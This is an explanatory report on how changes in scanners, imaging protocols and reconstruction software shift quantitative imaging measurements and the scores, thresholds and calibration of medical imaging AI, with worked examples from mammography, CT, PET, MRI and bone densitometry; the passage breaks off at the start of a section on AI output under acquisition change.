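# How Changes in Scanners and Imaging Protocols Affect Medical Imaging AI

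## What should a reader know about scanners, scores and thresholds?

Medical imaging AI is software that reads X-rays, CT scans and other medical images and gives clinicians a result, most often a numerical score for how suspicious an examination looks. Developers train it on large collections of past images with known outcomes. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes how it can be used in breast screening to help radiologists read images, sort low-risk from high-risk examinations, or replace a human reader. The pixel values it analyses depend on the patient, the scanner's hardware and settings, and the software that turns the detector's signal into a picture. A clinic that buys a new scanner, alters a setting or installs an update can therefore change the AI's results even if its patients stay the same.

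### From the detector to the decision

Taking a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, involves most of the steps that matter. A radiographer compresses the breast under a paddle, and an X-ray tube sends a beam through it. The tube's anode, filter and voltage determine the energy of the beam and therefore the contrast between tissues. An automatic exposure control sets how much radiation reaches the detector. A higher dose reduces noise in the image but exposes the woman to more radiation. The radiographer picks the paddle and, on some machines, the dose level. On others, a service engineer sets the dose at the clinic's request. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 UK mammography systems and found Siemens machines running at 80% to 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose.

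Software corrects the detector's raw values for defective elements and for uneven response across the detector's surface (the flat-field correction), producing the "for processing" image. Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* that this image's brightness range is far too wide for the human eye. The manufacturer's software therefore compresses the range, adjusts contrast and may sharpen edges or reduce noise, producing the "for presentation" image that radiologists read.

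This processing step is especially open to change. Manufacturers release new versions, many clinics choose among up to six standard looks, and some vendors' engineers adjust the picture on site to suit local preferences. In the UK audit, which covered little more than a year, each model of machine had between two and seven versions of workstation software in use across the country. An update can also change earlier steps. The notes for one version from the manufacturer Hologic list a higher dose for breasts up to 50 mm thick, along with an optional new way of processing the breast's edge. Clinics cannot always reverse an update that turns out badly. AI companies nevertheless build their products on "for presentation" images, largely because clinics rarely keep the unprocessed ones, so the models depend on processing choices that people made for human viewers.

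Computed tomography (CT) adds a step, because a computer must reconstruct cross-sections of the body from the scanner's raw X-ray measurements. The operator chooses the reconstruction kernel, a filter that sets how sharp or smooth the cross-sections look, from a menu. According to *Radiation dosimetry changes in radiotherapy treatment plans for adult patients*, some scanners offer many kernels, usually intended for particular tasks such as showing soft tissue or bone. One set of raw data can therefore yield several different images. Users can also adjust most of the other reconstruction parameters, according to *A deep look into radiomics*, a review of computer measurements taken from images. All these choices together make up the acquisition protocol. A hospital may keep a master copy of the protocol, but each scanner holds its own, and the copies can come to differ. *Implementation and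 evaluation of a protocol management system for automated review* describes staff having to go to each scanner to correct the differences by hand.

The finished image goes into an archive as a DICOM file, the standard format for medical images, with a header that records the machine, the software version and many of the settings. Routing software then has to pick out the right images and send them to the AI model. Five radiology societies warn in *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* that header data are often not enough for this, because study and series names vary and change, and some fields are left empty. Renaming a protocol at the scanner could therefore change which images the model receives.

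The model turns the images into a score. Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran a commercial product, ProFound AI, on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening programme, and it gave each a case score from 0 to 100. The software flags every case that scores at or above a threshold. The developer can change the model, whoever configures the software can change the threshold, and the programme decides what a flag leads to. In the Swiss programme's ordinary practice, without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, and if either sees something abnormal, a consensus conference decides whether to call the woman back. That conference discussed 6.3% of the examinations, and the programme recalled 3.1% of the women.

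### Counting right and wrong decisions

Blum and colleagues then simulated the AI deciding alone, with a threshold of 23. They counted as cancers the 115 found by screening and another 15 found within a year of a mammogram that radiologists had passed as clear. The two larger counts below are calculated from their percentages and rounded.

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Score 23 or above (flagged) | 109 | about 4,100 |
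| Score below 23 (not flagged) | 21 | about 18,440 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 109 of 130, or 84%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 82%. The recall rate is the share of everyone screened whom a reader or model would call back. If every flag led to a recall, the recall rate would be 18.6%, six times the radiologists' rate. Only about one in 39 of the women recalled would have cancer.

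A threshold sets both sensitivity and specificity, and this pair is called the operating point. Raising the threshold produces fewer false alarms but more missed cancers, and lowering it does the opposite. The radiologists worked at 88.5% sensitivity and 97.4% specificity, which looks better on both measures, but the comparison favours them because most of the cancers are in the table as a result of their finding them.

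The figure of 23 came from the Youden index, a statistical rule that picks the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, object to that rule because it treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important, which they almost never are in medicine. They would base the threshold on the consequences of the decision. A surgeon who operates on every patient with at least a 10% risk of cancer accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each necessary one, and clinicians can debate whether that is acceptable. This matters to anyone who later moves a threshold after a scanner change, because the old threshold may have reflected a judgement about harm or only a statistical optimum.

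To judge a model without choosing a threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under that curve, the AUC, is the probability that a random diseased case scores higher than a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. For the Swiss data, calculating it would mean pairing each of the 130 cancers with each of some 22,500 healthy examinations, nearly three million pairs, and finding the share in which the cancer scores higher. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, even though no patient would then reach the threshold for treatment.

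### Scanner calibration and model calibration

Physicists and statisticians both use the word calibration, for different things. Scanner calibration is the adjustment that makes a machine's readings agree with known physical values. CT offers the clearest case, because its scale has water as the fixed point. The European guideline *FDG PET/CT* gives the formula, in which μ stands for the measured attenuation, that is, how strongly a material weakens the beam:

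CT value (Hounsfield units) = 1,000 × (μ − μ_water) / μ_water

In CT, water must read 0, and a material that does not weaken the beam must read −1,000. A physicist can scan a phantom, a manufactured object with known properties, and see at once whether the readings are off. Images can still change when a scanner passes this check. For example, a sharper kernel can change every edge and the texture of the noise while leaving the average reading for water at 0. Mackenzie and colleagues note that medical physics departments do little routine testing of image processing in mammography.

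Model calibration is how closely a model's predicted probabilities match how often the disease is present. If a model gives 100 people a risk of 10%, about 10 of them should have the disease. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, link model calibration to measurement calibration, because when a measurement is systematically higher in one setting than in another, the predicted risks shift with it and the model loses calibration.

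Many scores are not probabilities. ProFound's case score expresses the software's certainty relative to the developer's own database, so a score of 23 does not mean a 23% risk. Among the Swiss women who scored 23 or more, fewer than 3% had cancer. Radiologists can still learn from experience what a score of 60 usually means, but a change of scanner can make that interpretation unreliable, just as it can make a probability unreliable.

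The basic tool for checking calibration is the calibration curve, which plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis and the observed share of disease on the vertical axis, either for groups of cases or as a smooth line. A well-calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. The model understates risk where the curve is above the diagonal and overstates it where the curve is below. The calibration slope should be 1, and it falls below 1 when high predictions are too high and low predictions are too low. The 2019 paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 people with the disease and 200 without to draw the curve. At the Swiss cancer rate, finding 200 people with cancer would take about 35,000 screening examinations.

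A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues' 2024 paper shows this for ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women it reached an AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than its probabilities implied. Their earlier paper compares two British models of heart-disease risk with AUCs of 0.771 and 0.776. At the usual 20% threshold, the well-calibrated model would select 110 of every 1,000 men for treatment, while the other, which overstated risk, would select 206.

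Two summary numbers recur in the research on imaging AI. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into groups and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |observed share in group g − mean predicted risk in group g|

Here n_g is the number of cases in the group and N is the total. Suppose a model gives 900 people a 2% risk and 100 people a 10% risk, and 3% of the first group and 20% of the second turn out to be ill. The ECE is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10, or 0.019. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, caution that the result depends on how the cases are grouped and becomes unreliable in small samples. They also use a different version, which compares the model's confidence in its preferred answer with how often that answer is right, so ECE figures from different papers may not be comparable. ECE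 can also be misleading when a disease is rare. A model that assigned every woman in the Swiss cohort a risk of zero would have an ECE of about 0.006, which looks excellent.

The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared distance between the predicted probability p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for disease and 0 for none:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A lower Brier score is better, and the score reflects ranking as well as calibration. Its scale depends on how common the disease is. *Validating and updating a risk model for pneumonia* explains that a model that assigns every patient the average risk gets a score of prevalence × (1 − prevalence). That is 0.25 when half the patients are ill, 0.09 when a tenth are, and about 0.006 in the Swiss cohort. A score of 0.05 would therefore be very good if half the patients were ill, but very poor in the Swiss cohort. Roschewitz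 and colleagues add the errors for both answers, ill and not ill, which doubles the score.

### Three ways in which the data can change

Developers validate a model and set its threshold on a particular collection of cases, the reference set. Later cases can differ from this set, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies these differences by cause, distinguishing the patient's real anatomy from the image of it. In acquisition shift, the same anatomy produces a different image because the scanner or protocol has changed. *RadEdit* (2023), which adopts this classification, includes scanner software among the causes. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is among those examined. Population shift is a change in the people examined, such as their age, sex or ethnicity, and therefore in their anatomy.

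These changes often occur together in real cases. Castro and colleagues imagine a brain-tumour model trained on mostly older patients in a powerful 3-tesla MRI scanner, then used on patients of other ages in ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. Image quality and anatomy both change, and the mix of tumour types changes with the patients' ages.

Each kind of shift affects a model differently and so needs a different remedy. Under pure prevalence shift, diseased and healthy people each look the same on the images as before. The model ranks patients as well as it did, and its sensitivity and specificity don't change, but its stated probabilities are still based on the old prevalence. Anyone who knows the new prevalence can correct them arithmetically. Acquisition shift requires adjusting the images, the model, or the scores and threshold for the scanner concerned. Castro and colleagues argue that under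 population shift, a sound model can be used unchanged if its training data included enough people like those in the new population. Otherwise, its performance isn't guaranteed, and the developer needs data from those people.

Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) warn in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* that a correction designed for prevalence shift may badly damage calibration when the images have changed instead. Suppose sharper images push all the scores up. Correcting for higher prevalence would then raise the probabilities further. The two kinds of shift are easy to confuse because both can alter the spread of scores in similar ways. Where disease is rare, though, a change in prevalence has little effect on how many people the AI flags. If cancer became twice as common in the Swiss cohort and nothing else changed, the AI would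 flag about 19.0% of women instead of 18.6%. A sudden large jump in flags at a screening clinic must therefore have a cause other than more cancer.

### Scanner changes and model updates

A clinic's AI results can also change when the model is updated, because a new version can give the same image a different score. When the scanner changes, the model and its threshold stay the same, but the images differ. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* simulates a manufacturer's update that sharpens the images from a clinic's only scanner. In this simulation, the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifts abruptly. The AI's developer has little control over such updates.

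The British study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography AI in two phases, first on 115,973 past mammograms and then live at 12 sites, where its output did not affect care. The live cases differed enough from the earlier ones that the threshold needed resetting, even though the model version was the same.

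A model update is much easier to check than a scanner change, because a clinic can run the old and new versions of the model on the same stored mammograms and compare the scores case by case. After a scanner change, the clinic can make this kind of comparison only if it kept the unprocessed images and can run them through both versions of the processing software. Even then, the comparison would not show the effects of a new detector or a change in dose, because those alter the signal before any image exists.

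## How much do imaging measurements change with the scanner and its settings?

Some radiology results are numbers, such as the share of a lung that emphysema has destroyed, the amount of tracer in a tumour or the bone density of a hip. Doctors compare these measurements with fixed cut-offs and with the patient's earlier scans. Some AI software calculates them, and other models work directly from the same pixels. A change in settings that alters a measurement therefore also alters the model's input.

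Researchers study these effects by scanning phantoms, which are test objects whose true values they know, or by scanning the same people twice before their bodies can change. With CT, they can also reconstruct the same raw data in two ways, so that any difference comes from software alone.

Repeatability is how much measurements vary under identical conditions, such as in two scans of the same patient on the same machine. Reproducibility is how much they vary when the scanner, site, software or operator differs. Researchers often express either as a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean.

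### Emphysema on CT

Lungs are mostly air, so they average around −850 Hounsfield units (HU), on a scale where air is −1,000 and water is 0. Emphysema destroys the walls between the air sacs, leaving larger pockets of air with even lower values. Software usually measures the disease as the percentage of lung voxels (three-dimensional pixels) below −950 HU.

The percentage of lung voxels below −950 HU depends on the lowest values in the lung, and image noise spreads the values out. If every voxel in a healthy lung should read −860 HU, noise with a standard deviation of 30 HU will push about 0.1% of them below −950 by chance. If the noise doubles to 60 HU, 6.7% will fall below −950, and the software will report mild emphysema in a lung that has none. The average stays at −860 in both cases.

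Lowering the radiation dose has this effect in patients. In *Emphysema quantification using chest CT*, den Harder, de Boer and colleagues (2018) scanned 22 people four times in one session, at the routine dose and three lower doses. They reconstructed each scan with filtered back projection, the conventional method, and with two kinds of iterative reconstruction, which uses a model of the scanning process to suppress noise. The table gives the median emphysema percentage.

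| Radiation dose | Filtered back projection | Hybrid iterative | Model-based iterative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 5.1% | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 45% lower | 8.0% | 2.5% | 1.2% |
| 60% lower | 10.2% | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| 75% lower | 14.3% | 3.5% | 0.9% |

Median measurements of the same lungs ranged from 0.9% to 14.3%. The study had no tissue samples, so it could not establish which figure was closest to the truth. It used filtered back projection at the routine dose as its reference because earlier researchers had used that kind of image when matching the −950 cut-off to diseased tissue.

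den Harder and colleagues also looked for cut-offs that would bring the other images into line. For filtered back projection, −960, −970 and −980 HU worked at the three reduced doses. For iterative reconstruction they had to move the cut-off the other way, to −930 or −940, and the correction was imperfect. It still gave too little emphysema in people with mild disease and too much in people with more. One new cut-off can correct the group's average and leave individual patients wrong.

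Newer scanners offer deep-learning reconstruction, which uses a neural network trained to separate noise from anatomy. The user chooses how strongly it acts. *Emphysema Quantification Using Ultra-Low-Dose Chest CT* (Yeom, Kim and colleagues, 2022) compared a standard scan with one at 11% of the dose in 32 men with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Mean emphysema was 14.3% on the standard scan. On the low-dose scan, it was 17.6% with filtered back projection, and 13.6%, 12.3% and 11.8% with the network set to low, medium and high. The low setting agreed well with the standard scan, so a hospital could safely use it to reduce radiation. But if the hospital later switched from low to high, its patients would appear to have less emphysema even if their lungs had not changed.

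The reconstruction kernel can matter more than the dose. In *Harmonizing the National Lung Screening Trial*, Krishnan, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied scans from a large American trial that used 23 scanner models at 33 institutions. Many participants had two sets of images made from the same raw data, one with a soft kernel and one with a sharp one. The sharp kernels amplified noise and gave higher emphysema percentages. The typical gap (the root mean square difference) ranged from 9 percentage points for one pair of GE kernels to 28 points for a Siemens pair. By comparison, cutting the dose by three quarters added about 9 points in the table above.

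Sharp kernels also generally gave smaller volumes of fat under the skin, while muscle volumes went up in some people and down in others. Sharp kernels themselves differ between scanners. When Krishnan and colleagues matched groups by age, sex and smoking, two sharp Siemens kernels gave emphysema distributions that differed by more than two standard deviations.

A thick CT slice averages an air pocket with the tissue above and below it, which raises the reading. In *The Impact of CT Reconstruction Parameters on Emphysema Index Quantification*, Mohamed, Abd El Bassset and El-Shahawy (2026) measured patches of emphysema in 31 people. The median reading rose from −996 HU in 0.6 mm slices to −959 HU in 10 mm slices. At 10 mm, at least a quarter of the patients had readings of −890 HU or higher, above the −950 HU cut-off for emphysema, although a person had selected the measured areas because they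 showed emphysema.

### Coronary calcium on CT

Tube voltage hardly changes the readings of lung or water, but it has a large effect on calcium, which absorbs low-energy X-rays much more strongly than soft tissue does. *Evaluating the use of diagnostic CT with flattening filter free beams* reports readings from a phantom with inserts of different materials, scanned on one Philips scanner. The densest bone insert read 1,387 HU at 100 kilovolts (kV), 1,192 at 120 kV and 1,081 at 140 kV. The reading for water changed by only 4 HU, and those for the lung inserts by no more than 5. At 120 kV, the dense insert ranged from 1,168 to 1,218 HU on scanners from three manufacturers.

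This matters for the coronary calcium score, which doctors use to estimate the risk of heart disease. The standard version is the Agatston score, introduced in 1990. Software finds each spot in the coronary arteries that reads at least 130 HU, multiplies its area A in square millimetres by a weight w, and adds up the results:

Agatston score = Σ w_i × A_i

*Optimization of HU threshold for coronary artery calcium scans* describes how the weight depends on the brightest point in the spot. The weight is 1 from 130 to 199 HU, 2 from 200 to 299, 3 from 300 to 399, and 4 from 400 upwards. These steps magnify small differences in peak brightness. A 10 mm² spot with a peak of 195 HU adds 10 to the score, but one with a peak of 205 HU adds 20.

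Hospitals that lower the tube voltage to reduce radiation need different cut-offs for calcium scoring. According to *Low Radiation Dose Calcium Scoring*, phantom work matched 130 HU at 120 kV to 147 HU at 100 kV. Researchers who changed only this cut-off, and not the HU ranges that set the density weights, got conflicting results. *Histogram-derived modified thresholds for coronary artery calcium scoring with lower tube voltage* cites one study that found scores equivalent to the standard and another that found a systematic bias.

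The voltage alone does not predict whether a calcium score will rise or fall. Lowering the voltage usually raises the score, but some scanners also put a tin filter in the beam to remove low-energy X-rays, which weakens the contrast of calcium. In *Feasibility of spectral shaping for detection and quantification of coronary calcifications*, a phantom's score fell from 638 at 120 kV to 601 at 100 kV with the tin filter. With the same change in settings, the score of an artificial artery that moved like a beating heart fell from 149 to 114.

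Reconstruction affects calcium scores less than emphysema measurements, but it can still move patients into a different risk category. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility of deep learning-based image reconstruction using TrueFidelity for coronary calcium scoring*, reconstructed the same raw data from 113 patients with different methods. Deep-learning reconstruction gave scores 14.5 points lower on average than filtered back projection. For an individual patient, the difference could be expected to range from 52 points higher to 81 points lower. Four patients dropped into a lower risk category. The correlation between the two sets of scores still rounded to 1.000, because a consistent shift does not lower correlation.

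Ledda, Milanese and colleagues (2024), in *Coronary calcium score and emphysema extent on different CT radiation dose protocols*, used commercial AI software to measure coronary calcium and emphysema. Their 361 volunteers in a lung screening programme each had a low-dose and an ultra-low-dose scan within a single breath-hold. From the low-dose to the ultra-low-dose scan, the median calcium score fell from 53.8 to 27.3, while median emphysema rose from 1.5% to 3.5%. The number of people with more than 5% emphysema rose from 47 to 132 out of 356. The ultra-low-dose scan also used a tin filter, and some of its images had a different kernel and stronger noise reduction. To compensate, the software converted sharp images to soft ones before measuring, but only 57% of people stayed in the same emphysema category, compared with 84% for calcium.

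### Photon-counting CT

Conventional CT detectors add up the energy of the X-rays that reach them. Photon-counting detectors, which hospitals have recently begun to use, record each X-ray photon and its energy separately, which gives finer detail and less noise. Fink, Koetzier and colleagues (2026), in *Coronary artery calcium scoring*, tested whether the new detector makes calcium scores more consistent. They put nine artificial calcifications in a chest phantom of three sizes and scanned each size five times per protocol, shifting it by about 5 mm and turning it by 2° between scans. They cite earlier work in patients in which a slightly different starting position could have put 9% of people in another risk group.

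On the new photon-counting scanner, lowering the voltage from 120 to 90 kV increased the spread of scores by 67%, and thinner slices reduced it. The best protocol used 120 kV, 1 mm slices, three quarters of the usual dose and mild iterative reconstruction. Its scores varied 37% less than those of the standard photon-counting protocol, and 66% less than those of an improved protocol on conventional scanners.

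That last figure overstates the detector's benefit, because the conventional results were pooled from four manufacturers' scanners and much of their spread came from differences between brands. Compared with the most similar conventional scanner from the same manufacturer, the reduction was 16%. With the new protocol, the median total score did not change significantly, but low-density calcifications scored 28% to 55% higher and most of the dense ones about 10% lower. A patient with many low-density calcifications could therefore score higher on a new scanner even if the hospital's average stayed the same.

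### Tracer uptake on PET

Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where a radioactive tracer collects in the body. The most common tracer, FDG, resembles sugar, and many tumours take up a lot of it. The standardised uptake value (SUV) compares the concentration in a tissue with what it would be if the tracer had spread evenly through the body:

SUV = activity in tissue (kBq/mL) / [injected activity (kBq) / body weight (g)]

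The SUV calculation corrects both the tissue activity and the injected activity for radioactive decay. Suppose a patient weighs 70 kg and has received 210,000 kBq, or 3 kBq for each gram of body weight. A tumour with 15 kBq/mL has an SUV of 5.0. If the scanner calibration is 10% too high, the tumour will read 16.5 kBq/mL and the SUV will also be 10% too high, at 5.5. Staff measure the injected activity with a separate instrument called a dose calibrator, and if it reads too high, the SUV will be too low. If both instruments read 10% high, the errors cancel. Physicists therefore check the two against each other by measuring some tracer in the dose calibrator, mixing it evenly into a water-filled phantom and confirming that the scanner gives an SUV of 1.

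The European accreditation programme, EARL, accepts an error of up to 10% either way on this test, according to *Implications of the Harmonization of [18F]FDG-PET/CT Imaging for Response Assessment of Treatment*. Two accredited scanners at opposite ends of that range would differ by 22% on the same patient. *Usefulness of semi-automatic harmonization strategy of standardized uptake values* allowed only 5% and had to exclude one of 16 scanners because it read too low. Some hospitals do not keep up with the checks. *Quality Assessment in FDG-PET/CT Imaging of Head-and-Neck Cancer* reports that international audits, mostly in South America and Asia, found 68.3% conformance on equipment quality control, the lowest figure for any area audited.

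Reconstruction is a separate source of error that does not show up in scans of the uniform phantom. PET images are blurred, so signal from a small tumour spills into its surroundings and the tumour's measured value is too low. Newer software models the blur and recovers more of the signal. Physicists measure this recovery using glass spheres of known activity. The recovery coefficient is the measured concentration divided by the true one. For the smallest sphere, 10 mm across, the average coefficient had to be between 0.27 and 0.43 under EARL's original standard, and must be between 0.39 and 0.61 under its second. If a hospital moved from the middle of the first range to the middle of the second, its measured value for such a sphere would rise by 43%, even with the scanner calibration unchanged.

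Hospitals can blur the sharper images to make them comparable. *Positron emission tomography PET/CT harmonisation study of different clinical PET/CT scanners* describes a scanner that met the original EARL limits without the blur-correcting software but not with it. A 5.7 mm smoothing filter brought it back within the limits. *A review of harmonization strategies for quantitative PET* explains that EARL introduced its second standard because technology had advanced and meeting the first sometimes meant degrading images from high-resolution scanners.

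### Diffusion and relaxation times on MRI

The brightness of an ordinary MRI scan has no physical unit, but some MRI methods do produce measurements. The apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) expresses how freely water moves in a tissue. Densely packed cells hinder the movement, so many tumours have a low ADC. The scanner takes at least two images with different sensitivity to movement, known as the b-value, and compares their signals S:

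ADC = ln(S_low b / S_high b) / (b_high − b_low)

The ADC formula uses a ratio, so overall brightness cancels out, but errors in the b-value remain. The b-value depends on the square of the strength of the scanner's magnetic gradients, so gradients that are 2% too strong change the ADC by about 4%. The choice of b-values also matters because the signal from living tissue does not follow a single exponential curve as the b-value increases.

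Modern scanners agree closely on the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC) when they scan a phantom. *Quantifying multi-institutional ADC measurement variability of 1.5 T MR-Linacs* (2025) compared three scanners built into radiotherapy machines and found coefficients of variation between them of about 1% or less in water. This was an easy test because it used one type of scanner and a favourable material. Yung, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative evaluation of apparent diffusion coefficient in a large multi-unit institution*, scanned a phantom on 23 machines from two manufacturers. The error grew as the ADC fell, so results for water can understate the error at the lower ADCs of many tumours.

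Measurements vary more in people than in phantoms. *Quantitative Magnetic Resonance Imaging (qMRI) of the Small Bowel in Crohn's Disease* reports repeat measurements in ten healthy volunteers. The coefficient of variation was 5% for the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), 8% for T1, the time that tissue takes to recover its magnetisation after a radio pulse, and 21% for T2, which describes how fast the signal fades. Measurements of other organs may vary less, because the bowel moves. T1 also gets longer in a stronger magnet, so a hospital that replaces a 1.5-tesla scanner with a 3-tesla one should expect different T1 values even if both machines measure perfectly.

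### Bone density when a machine is replaced

Dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA) measures bone mineral density, in grams per square centimetre, by comparing how two X-ray energies pass through the body. Doctors follow patients for years, and bone density changes little from one year to the next. *Cross-Calibration of GE Healthcare Lunar Prodigy and iDXA Dual-Energy X-Ray Densitometers* reports that the systematic difference between two machines can exceed this yearly change. Suppose a woman's hip measures 0.800 g/cm² and she loses 2% of her bone, leaving 0.784. If her clinic has since bought a machine that reads 3% higher, her next result will be 0.808, and she will appear to have gained bone.

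Cross-calibration prevents this. Before removing the old machine, staff scan a group of people on both machines and fit an equation that converts old values to the new scale. The International Society for Clinical Densitometry recommends doing this with people whenever a clinic changes to a different model, even one from the same manufacturer. A Finnish study of bone loss that began in 1989 has used four scanners so far, so its long-term results depend on these conversions.

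Scanning a phantom is more convenient but tests less. In *Sex and age specific bone mineral density trends in Sri Lankan adults*, five sites scanned the same artificial spine and agreed within 1%, so the researchers applied no corrections. That was reasonable for the spine, but *Cross-Calibration of iDXA and pQCT Scanners at Rural and Urban Research Sites* reports that two scanners of the same model in The Gambia agreed at the hip and spine but differed on whole-body bone density, fat and lean mass. Conversion equations removed these differences. *Methodological standards for body composition assessment* notes that DXA results for fat and muscle can also differ between software versions, and advises patients to return to the machine they used last time.

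### Deciding whether a patient has changed

A doctor who compares two scans needs to know how large a difference can arise by chance. The starting point is the within-subject standard deviation (wSD), the spread of repeated measurements in a patient who has not changed. A difference between two measurements contains the error of both, so its standard deviation is √2 × wSD. About 95% of chance differences lie within 1.96 standard deviations, and 1.96 × √2 is 2.77. This gives the repeatability coefficient (RC):

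RC = 2.77 × wSD

A measured change larger than the repeatability coefficient (RC) is probably real. The Quantitative Imaging Biomarkers Alliance (QIBA), which wrote measurement standards, put the within-subject coefficient of variation for a tumour's maximum SUV on PET at 10% to 12% when a hospital follows its FDG standard.

Suppose a tumour's standardised uptake value (SUV) falls from 8.0 to 6.5 after treatment. With a coefficient of variation of 11% and an average SUV of 7.25, the within-subject standard deviation (wSD) is 0.80, and the repeatability coefficient (RC) is 2.77 × 0.80, or 2.2. The fall of 1.5 is smaller than the RC, so the doctor cannot conclude that the tumour has responded, but a fall to 5.0 would be convincing evidence of a response.

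This reasoning holds only if both scans come from the same scanner with the same protocol. Suppose the tumour's true SUV was 7.25 throughout. A first scanner that read 10% high would give 8.0, and a second that read 10% low would give 6.5. The whole apparent response would come from two machines that had both passed the European calibration test. When scanners differ, the calculation must include the variation between them:

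Reproducibility coefficient = 2.77 × √(wSD² + between-scanner SD²)

If scanners typically differ by 0.5 SUV, the limit in this example rises from 2.2 to 2.6. Including this variation in the limit is appropriate when a patient might be scanned on any machine in a large group. When a hospital replaces one scanner with another, everyone's results shift in the same direction, so cross-calibration is the better remedy.

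Bone density clinics do the same calculation and call the result the "least significant change". *Updated practice guideline for dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry (DXA)* recommends that each clinic calculate its own value and recalculate it when it installs a new system.

### Phantoms, drift and measurement standards

The same DXA guideline recommends scanning a spine phantom every day, or at least three times a week, and plotting the results. The plot can reveal calibration drift, a gradual change in the scanner's measurements of the same object. If a result falls outside the set limits, a service engineer should examine the scanner.

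Drift in CT appears to be small. *Quantification of the difference in hounsfield units of an electron density phantom* (2025) followed two veterinary scanners for three years and found a slight upward trend for some materials. *Phantomless calibration of glenoid trabecular bone density* (2026) found standard deviations of less than 2 HU in repeated scans of a phantom on one machine. These studies cover few scanners, but they suggest that a deliberate change of kernel or voltage is the larger danger on CT, because it can shift a measurement by far more in a single day.

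The Quantitative Imaging Biomarker Alliance (QIBA), run by the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), published standards called profiles to try to limit variation across the whole process. *Statistical Issues in Testing Conformance with the Quantitative Imaging Biomarker Alliance (QIBA)* (Obuchowski, Buckler and colleagues, 2016) explains that each profile makes one or more claims about how well a measurement performs. Hospitals and manufacturers that meet the profile's requirements can rely on those claims.

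*Whole Process of Standardization of Diffusion-Weighted Imaging* lists the diffusion profile's requirements for the water tube at the centre of a phantom, where the true ADC is 1.1 × 10⁻³ mm²/s. The measured ADC must be within 4% of the true value, and changing the b-values must not change it by more than 2%. The coefficient of variation must stay below 0.5% in the short term and 2.2% in the long term.

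Many scanners can meet such limits. The scanners in *Multi-institution longitudinal apparent diffusion coefficient measurements in a diffusion weighted imaging phantom* (2025) met the profile's requirements for bias and short-term repeatability, though all came from one manufacturer and had the same field strength. Water diffuses faster when it is warmer, so staff also have to control the phantom's temperature or correct for it. After such a correction, the scanners' measurements in *Normalization of temperature effects for quality assurance* varied by 1.3%.

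QIBA no longer exists in its original form. In 2023 RSNA began moving QIBA's work to a Quantitative Imaging Committee, which focuses on getting hospitals and trials to use the profiles. An independent successor, the Quantitative Medical Imaging Coalition, launched in November 2025 to continue the technical work. Carey reports in *Advancing precision medicine through quantitative imaging* that the coalition has more than 300 volunteer experts and 15 committees. It plans to extend the profiles into guidelines for every step from acquisition to analysis, and wants manufacturers to build suitable settings into their scanners.

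### Why quality control can miss a change

Routine tests can miss a change that matters to a model because many of them measure averages. In the study by Yeom and colleagues, the mean lung reading stayed between −849 and −851 HU in all five reconstructions of the low-dose scan, while the emphysema percentage ranged from 17.6% to 11.8% and noise fell by more than two thirds. *Impact of a deep-learning image reconstruction algorithm on image quality* found the same pattern in muscle, where replacing iterative reconstruction with the smoothest deep-learning setting reduced noise from 52 to 20 HU but changed the average by only 1 HU. A model that has learned from texture and edges receives a very different image even when the averages barely change.

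Tests of noise and sharpness would detect some of this, but phantoms are also simpler than patients. Before studying patients, Kim and colleagues scanned a heart phantom with a single calcification. Its score was nearly the same with filtered back projection (59.3) and deep-learning reconstruction (59.1), but patients' scores fell. The phantom's one dense, well-defined deposit could not represent the small and faint ones in real arteries. A phantom of one size also cannot show the effect of differences in body size. A large patient filters out more of the low-energy X-rays than a small one, and *Asynchronous calibration of a CT scanner for bone mineral density estimation* names this effect, beam hardening, as one reason why readings for dense bone vary between patients.

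A scanner can also pass quality control after a change that could affect an AI model. A pass means that the machine works within its tolerance, and a new reconstruction kernel or stronger noise reduction is not a fault. To detect such a change, a physicist would have to scan the phantom with the clinical protocol, reconstruct the images exactly as the hospital does for patients, and compare noise texture and sharpness with the values from before the change. Manufacturers could help by disclosing what their software does, but Carey reports that they regard some of the relevant reconstruction methods as a competitive advantage.

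## How does an AI model's output change when only the acquisition changes?

A hospital that compares its AI results before and after a scanner change is also comparing different patients. Researchers avoid this problem by running the model on several reconstructions of one CT scan, or on MRI scans of the same people taken on different machines. They can also alter stored images digitally, which changes one property at a time but may not reproduce what a real scanner does.

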